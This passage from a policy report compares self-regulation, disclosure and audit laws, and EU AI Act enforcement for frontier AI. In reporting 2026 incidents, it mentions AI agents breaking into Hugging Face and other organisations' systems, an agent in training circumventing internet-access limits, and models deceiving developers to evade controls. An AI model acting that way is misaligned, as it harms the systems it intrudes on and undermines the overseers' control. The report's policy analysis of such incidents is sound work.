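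That access became less reliable in 2026. In June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic disabled both models because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that foreign customers regained Fable 5 on 1 July, after Anthropic began checking nationality, but that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

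Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not establish why. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI still had pre-release access to another developer's model. The British government pointed out in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier.

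Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the claim to Politico and quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, AISI would get the models later, possibly too late to influence their release.

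This weakens the claim that good relations secure access. AISI had good relations with Anthropic but no agreement it could enforce, and it did not get access to a model that both sides had reason to want tested. This does not show that the companies had become hostile to Britain, and a British law might have run into the same American restrictions.

### The companies' own pauses

Defenders of self-regulation can point to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations'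 systems during tests, stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

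No regulator ordered these costly decisions, and they are better evidence of responsible behaviour than any published framework. They make it hard to argue that companies will never put safety ahead of a product launch. But most of them followed an incident in which a model had already escaped its limits, and the companies themselves decided how long to wait and when it was safe to resume. SB 53 also already required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the decisions were not a pure test of voluntary action.

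### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives, one each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing came in the same week as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. However, both companies had joined the White House and Seoul commitments.

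The accord fits on one page. Its technical safeguards include monitoring each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, and preventing it from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check that the safeguards work, and a board committee oversees fixes for any problems they report.

The auditor and the board committee fill gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. The internal team would also help, because a monitoring system that nobody checks can fail without anyone noticing. But each company can choose its own auditor, the auditor reports to the board, and nobody has to tell the public or the government what the auditor found. Wang and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them. The accord does not specify this evidence.

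The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

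### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

The chemical industry tried a similar approach for longer. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and plant safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the toxic emissions of member companies with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

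The comparison with AI is imperfect. The chemical industry included many small companies the public had never heard of, while a handful of famous AI developers attract constant scrutiny. King and Lenox could also measure results because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for the safety of AI developers, so a similar failure would be harder to detect.

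Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a form of self-regulation that could eventually carry penalties. In July 2026 he called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. An article in Lawfare had proposed a similar body in April, and Google had adopted the structure in June.

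FINRA is a private organisation funded by its industry, but its authority comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, allows an association of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), write rules for its members and punish those who break them. The SEC must approve most rule changes and can overturn punishments. Firms could once stay outside the association and have the SEC supervise them directly. In 1983 Congress required almost every broker-dealer that does business with the public to join, so expulsion can now put a firm out of business.

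In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body to which developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of tests and update those tests perhaps every quarter. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board, and industry would provide most of the money. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever their developers were based. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

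FINRA's industry funding model would suit the body well, because it could pay for the specialists and computing power that a government agency might struggle to afford. Regular updates would keep some of the speed that makes voluntary commitments attractive. Hassabis also wants the body to eventually develop secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them.

FINRA's independence would be harder to copy. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. A body for frontier AI might depend on half a dozen companies for most of its money and much of its technical knowledge. There is already some reason to worry about industry influence. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Trump's June order on voluntary vetting had reportedly included a 90-day period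 until lobbying weakened the order.

Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Hassabis's rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, nevertheless supported the proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous ones. They also prefer a single American system to separate state rules, so their support is partly commercial convenience. Even so, three of the people with the most to gain from self-regulation no longer argue that companies should simply report on themselves.

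In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that a few days later the White House was reviewing a plan that followed the same model and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The September accord did not create such a body. Developers and the government could set up the voluntary stage by agreement, but a body that could keep a model off the American market would almost certainly need a law from Congress, as FINRA did.

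## The case for disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm. These laws do not depend on a powerful new body, and none of the three states approves models before release.

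Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws suit a government that does not yet know what good safety practice looks like. The government can require a company to write down the safety techniques it uses, and a court can later decide whether the company used them. American securities law has worked similarly since the 1930s. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its finances and have an independent accountant audit them, but no federal official decides whether the shares are worth buying.

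Supporters also point out that disclosure puts little burden on careful companies. California's legislators noted in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough. Without a law, a company that publishes an alarming test result may lose customers to a rival that has the same problem and keeps quiet. A law that makes both publish reduces that disadvantage. Disclosure need not delay a release either, because a company can publish its report on the day the model comes out.

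The idea has spread well beyond these three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the EU's law and companies' own policies, and describes a rough consensus that governments and companies shaped together. They still disagree about definitions and whom the rules should cover.

### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed in 2025. State Assembly staff called it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", and said it pursued safety through transparency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators dropped requirements including annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

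Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and two have built on it, bringing back much of what he had vetoed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of California's definitions but restores the 72-hour deadline. Illinois restored both the deadline and the audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

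### Frameworks and model reports

The central document in all three laws is the safety framework. The states define a large frontier developer by training compute and annual revenue above $500 million. Each such developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics. The developer must explain how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

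New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that promises to consider suitable safeguards has arguably described an approach, but it would have more trouble claiming that this promise describes in detail how it handles the topic.

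Companies must review their frameworks every year, but they can change them at any time. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore remove a promise to pause from its legally required framework by publicly explaining why, much as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy.

Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and larger companies must disclose more. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

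Companies don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally, but large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from that use every three months. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may turn out to be as important as the reports. A developer may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not misrepresent how well it follows its framework. The law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes. If a company announced that outside experts had tested its new model for biological risks, when it had given them only a much weaker early version, the state's Attorney General could take it to court, whereas under a voluntary commitment it would risk embarrassment.

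The fines are small for companies of this size. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. Publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry most developers more than the money. The main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by never publishing its model report.

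### Incidents and whistleblowers

The three states share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

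A developer might have no duty to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody was hurt, although the state would surely want to know before anyone used the stolen model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a less clear case. Unless the damage was catastrophic, OpenAI's duty to tell California would have depended on whether its agents had deceived the company and whether they had made a catastrophe materially more likely, and lawyers could dispute both.

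Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, but within 72 hours in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) lists this difference among the Act's marked departures from California's law. New York's deadline also runs from the moment the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its internal investigation open. Illinois uses the same test and deadline. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

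The public will see very little of what the incident reports contain, because they are exempt from public records laws and the states will publish only anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outside researchers from using the reports to check a particular developer's safety claims.

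Employees could reveal some of what the documents leave out. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who raises a concern, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a complaint does not see it.

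An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. The new protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Engineers outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

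Illinois has similar protections. New York's Act has none, which is surprising because the law relies on companies to describe their own conduct accurately. Someone on the safety team is usually best placed to know when a company is no longer following its framework.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider move from trusting companies' own documents to verifying them.

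The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, would require a large developer to hire a firm with experience of frontier model safety for an audit each year. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer could require it to read them on company premises and could restrict note-taking.

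The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This goes well beyond the White House Accord, under which nobody outside the company needs to learn what the auditor found. But the auditor still depends on the developer for its fee, and the engrossed text entitles even state officials to only a redacted copy.

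The table sets out the main duties in each state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish, follow and review yearly | The same, but describe each topic "in detail" | Publish, follow and review yearly |
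| Model report | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | No provision in the Act | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel |
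| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who can sue for the fines | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |

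Lawyers disagree about how well the three states' laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model taking shape. The second description seems more accurate for the main duties. A developer will still have to deal with three sets of officials, but it can write one framework for all three states and follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere, since a report early enough for New York is early enough for California.

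### Registration of auditors and developers

Two California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors themselves. The case for registering auditors is clear when the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. A public register shows officials who is doing the audits and gives people somewhere to complain about them. If the state can remove a firm from the register, the firm also has something to lose by approving whatever a client submits.

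Registration does not show that an auditor is competent. The American accounting profession learned this when the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud that its auditor had failed to stop. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which also sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. Illinois tells its AI auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices. Accountants have had decades to develop such standards, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so an early register of AI auditors may mostly show which firms are willing to do the work.

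New York and Illinois also register large developers. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act gives officials no power to reject a statement because they think the company's model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, which a company of this size could easily afford. The registration fee probably matters more, because it gives the new office income that does not depend on each year's state budget.

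### Complying with a weak framework

The most serious objection to these laws is that a company can obey them and still be careless. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help novices make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold until its safeguards are ready. Another promises only to "consider appropriate measures" if it becomes concerned. Both have described their approach, but the second has promised so little that it could hardly break its word, whereas the first would break the law by releasing a model too early.

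The duty to follow one's own framework may therefore penalize the more careful company. A sensible lawyer would advise the first developer to make its promises vaguer. Vague wording was already common in the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. An audit does not solve this problem, because an auditor who checks the second developer would probably have to report that it had substantially complied.

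Defenders can reasonably reply that without the law, the first developer could ignore its promise without telling anyone, and now it cannot safely do that. If it weakens the promise, it must publish the change and its reasons, so journalists, customers, rival companies and legislators can see what it gave up. A collection of public frameworks would also show legislators which practices several companies already follow, and they could make those practices compulsory with less fear of demanding something impossible.

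Audits also help because outsiders can read a company's framework but cannot watch the company carry it out. A framework might promise that a senior safety officer will review every release, but only someone with access to internal records can find out whether the officer had two weeks for the review or two hours. Publication and audits together make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but neither makes it promise more.

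The first prominent dispute under SB 53 was about this kind of wording. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or undermining its developer's control, and that OpenAI had not implemented them. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

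Because OpenAI had published a promise, the Midas Project, an outside group, could much more easily compare it with a particular release and make a specific accusation. But OpenAI had written the rule and could also offer the most generous reading of it. The Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide which reading was right, because only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so no official in those states could have tested the question in court either.

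One remedy is to set a minimum standard for the frameworks. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that wants federal rules for the few largest developers, proposes "minimally adequate" safety standards for published frameworks and wants the government to provide independent assurance that companies meet them. It also wants the government to receive regular, confidential information about how far companies are automating their own AI research. Its plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a reasonable response to the worry that early standards will become outdated.

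A minimum standard would deal with the second developer in the example. It would also give up part of what makes disclosure laws attractive, because officials would have to decide what counts as adequate while experts are still unsure. The standard could start with less controversial requirements, such as having developers name the person who can stop a release and state the test result that would lead that person to do so.

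### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a national version of the same approach. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

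On 23 July they and two more members from each party introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as a national framework based on risk. The bill's full name, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, describes its contents fairly well.

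The bill divides developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The lowest tier covers any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

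Spending matters in these definitions because a young company can train a very capable model before it has much revenue. For example, a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI development but earns only $200 million a year would be a large developer under the federal bill. But it would fall below the three states' revenue threshold, so none of those states would require it to publish a safety framework.

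The federal bill's duties resemble those in Illinois. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers would have to undergo the audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress passed the bill, audits would no longer depend on one state's law. The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, whereas ARI would let states exceed the federal minimum.

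Some in Congress would prefer the government to do more of the checking. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a hearing that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models. The committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records her call to involve the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security. Their expertise would help most where private auditors lack it. A firm that can competently check whether a company followed its procedures may know very little about nuclear weapons, and much of what it would need to know is secret.

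Government testing and private audits could complement each other. Federal scientists could examine what a model can do, while auditors checked whether the company had done what it promised. The government would need enough skilled staff to test each model promptly, though, or companies would soon complain that the testing programme had become an approval process that delayed their releases.

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by the autumn. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both Obernolte and Trahan sit, and to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that members of both parties were putting forward proposals on AI in September, after several incidents in which developers appeared to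 have lost control of their models. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

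## The case for detailed duties under a central authority

The European Union requires more of frontier developers than California, New York or Illinois does. Under its AI Act, developers must assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, even if they promise less in their own safety frameworks. A company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" could do so and still break EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

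A company usually offers the same model in all 27 EU member states. Supporters of a central authority argue that one specialist office can therefore examine the model for all of them, and that the company then has one set of rules to follow.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act's duties on providers of foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", took effect in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers must also explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build products on them.

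This last duty is relevant to DSIT's fictional recruitment case, in which a British software company built a tool on a foreign developer's biased model. EU law would give the company a right to information about the model, so it might find the bias before selling the tool. The rejected applicant would still have no easy claim against the developer.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that depend on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. In most cases a developer can tell from a compute threshold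 that its model is in this category, and it must then notify the Commission.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack.

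The duty to mitigate covers development, a stage that British sector regulators mostly cannot reach. Developers can't avoid this duty by publishing a model's weights. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or how soon it must report an incident. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides many of these details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

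Under the safety chapter, a signatory first writes a safety framework much like those that American states require. For each new model, it then gives the AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory must bring in outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or that it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

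The Code also defines "undue delay" in days. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach. In California, such a theft must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, so the EU would learn of it while there was still time to warn people.

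*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

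Signing the Code has limited legal effect, because the duties come from the Act and apply to Meta even though it did not sign. Under *Article 55*, a systemic-risk provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Complying with an official standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the company obeys the law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that codes of practice create no such presumption.

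The practical difference is larger. The Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them, so a sensible company will take them seriously.

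### From a request for information to a fine

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had three powers over model providers. Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate.

The Commission can first request documents, such as test results or a summary of training data. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code if necessary. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the Commission to a systemic risk.

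The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without the provider having to admit that it broke the law.

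Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion, thousands of times what California can charge for a single violation. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or denies access to its model, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties* shows, so a developer cannot count on a smaller fine for refusing to cooperate than for the violation it is hiding.

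### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. Its first formal requests were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, during the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn.

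Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not named the recipients.

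Some of the questions concerned the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about its model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the Office could only have asked again.

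Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because they happened during tests. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a model still under test may not have reached that market. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. If the courts side with the companies, the Act would have a gap at the stage where the most alarming incidents of 2026 began.

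The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology site Heise. AISI had access to Mythos much earlier than the EU, but the Commission had no power to demand access for most of the EU's wait, so the delay is weak evidence against binding law.

No public finding of a breach or fine against a model provider had followed by early December.

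### Which authority supervises what

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive authority over many products that developers build on their own models. The table shows the division of authority after the 2026 changes.

| What needs supervision | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot or other system from the model's developer, or from a company in the same group | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
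| An AI system within a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that an unrelated company builds on the model | National authority |
| The developer's own system, if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, helps run critical infrastructure or assists judges | National authority |
| Systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves, in certain fields | National authority |
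| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If a bank built a customer assistant on OpenAI's model, and a fault in the model caused the assistant to give customers wrong figures, a national authority could therefore press the bank while the AI Office pressed OpenAI. Britain has regulators that could press the bank, but no equivalent of the AI Office to press OpenAI.

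The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, in a text published by the Council of the EU, aimed to centralise oversight of a large number of AI systems. The final law extended the Office's authority to systems from companies in the same group as the model's developer, and to systems within the largest online platforms. It also left several sensitive fields to national authorities, as AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Governments thus kept control where they already had specialist supervisors, for much the same reasons British ministers give for relying on theirs.

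A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the Office's control can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. Before taking such a system off a country's market, the Office must notify that country's authority. These rules should stop the Office and national authorities from ignoring each other, although four months is a long time if a dangerous product is already in use.

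The European Artificial Intelligence Board has a representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and tries to keep national authorities consistent, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate. The Board cannot investigate or fine a company, so it is a coordinating body much like Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, except that the Board is established by statute.

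Some rules need both national and central authorities. The Omnibus banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

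### Staff and readiness

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but these depended on the EU's 2027 budget. AISI, which has no laws to enforce, has more technical specialists than those two teams combined have staff.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also adds to the Office's workload by requiring it to supervise the developers' own chatbots as well as the models.

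National enforcement has had more trouble. The Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They mainly cited delays to technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. After enforcement began, the European Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

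### South Korea and China

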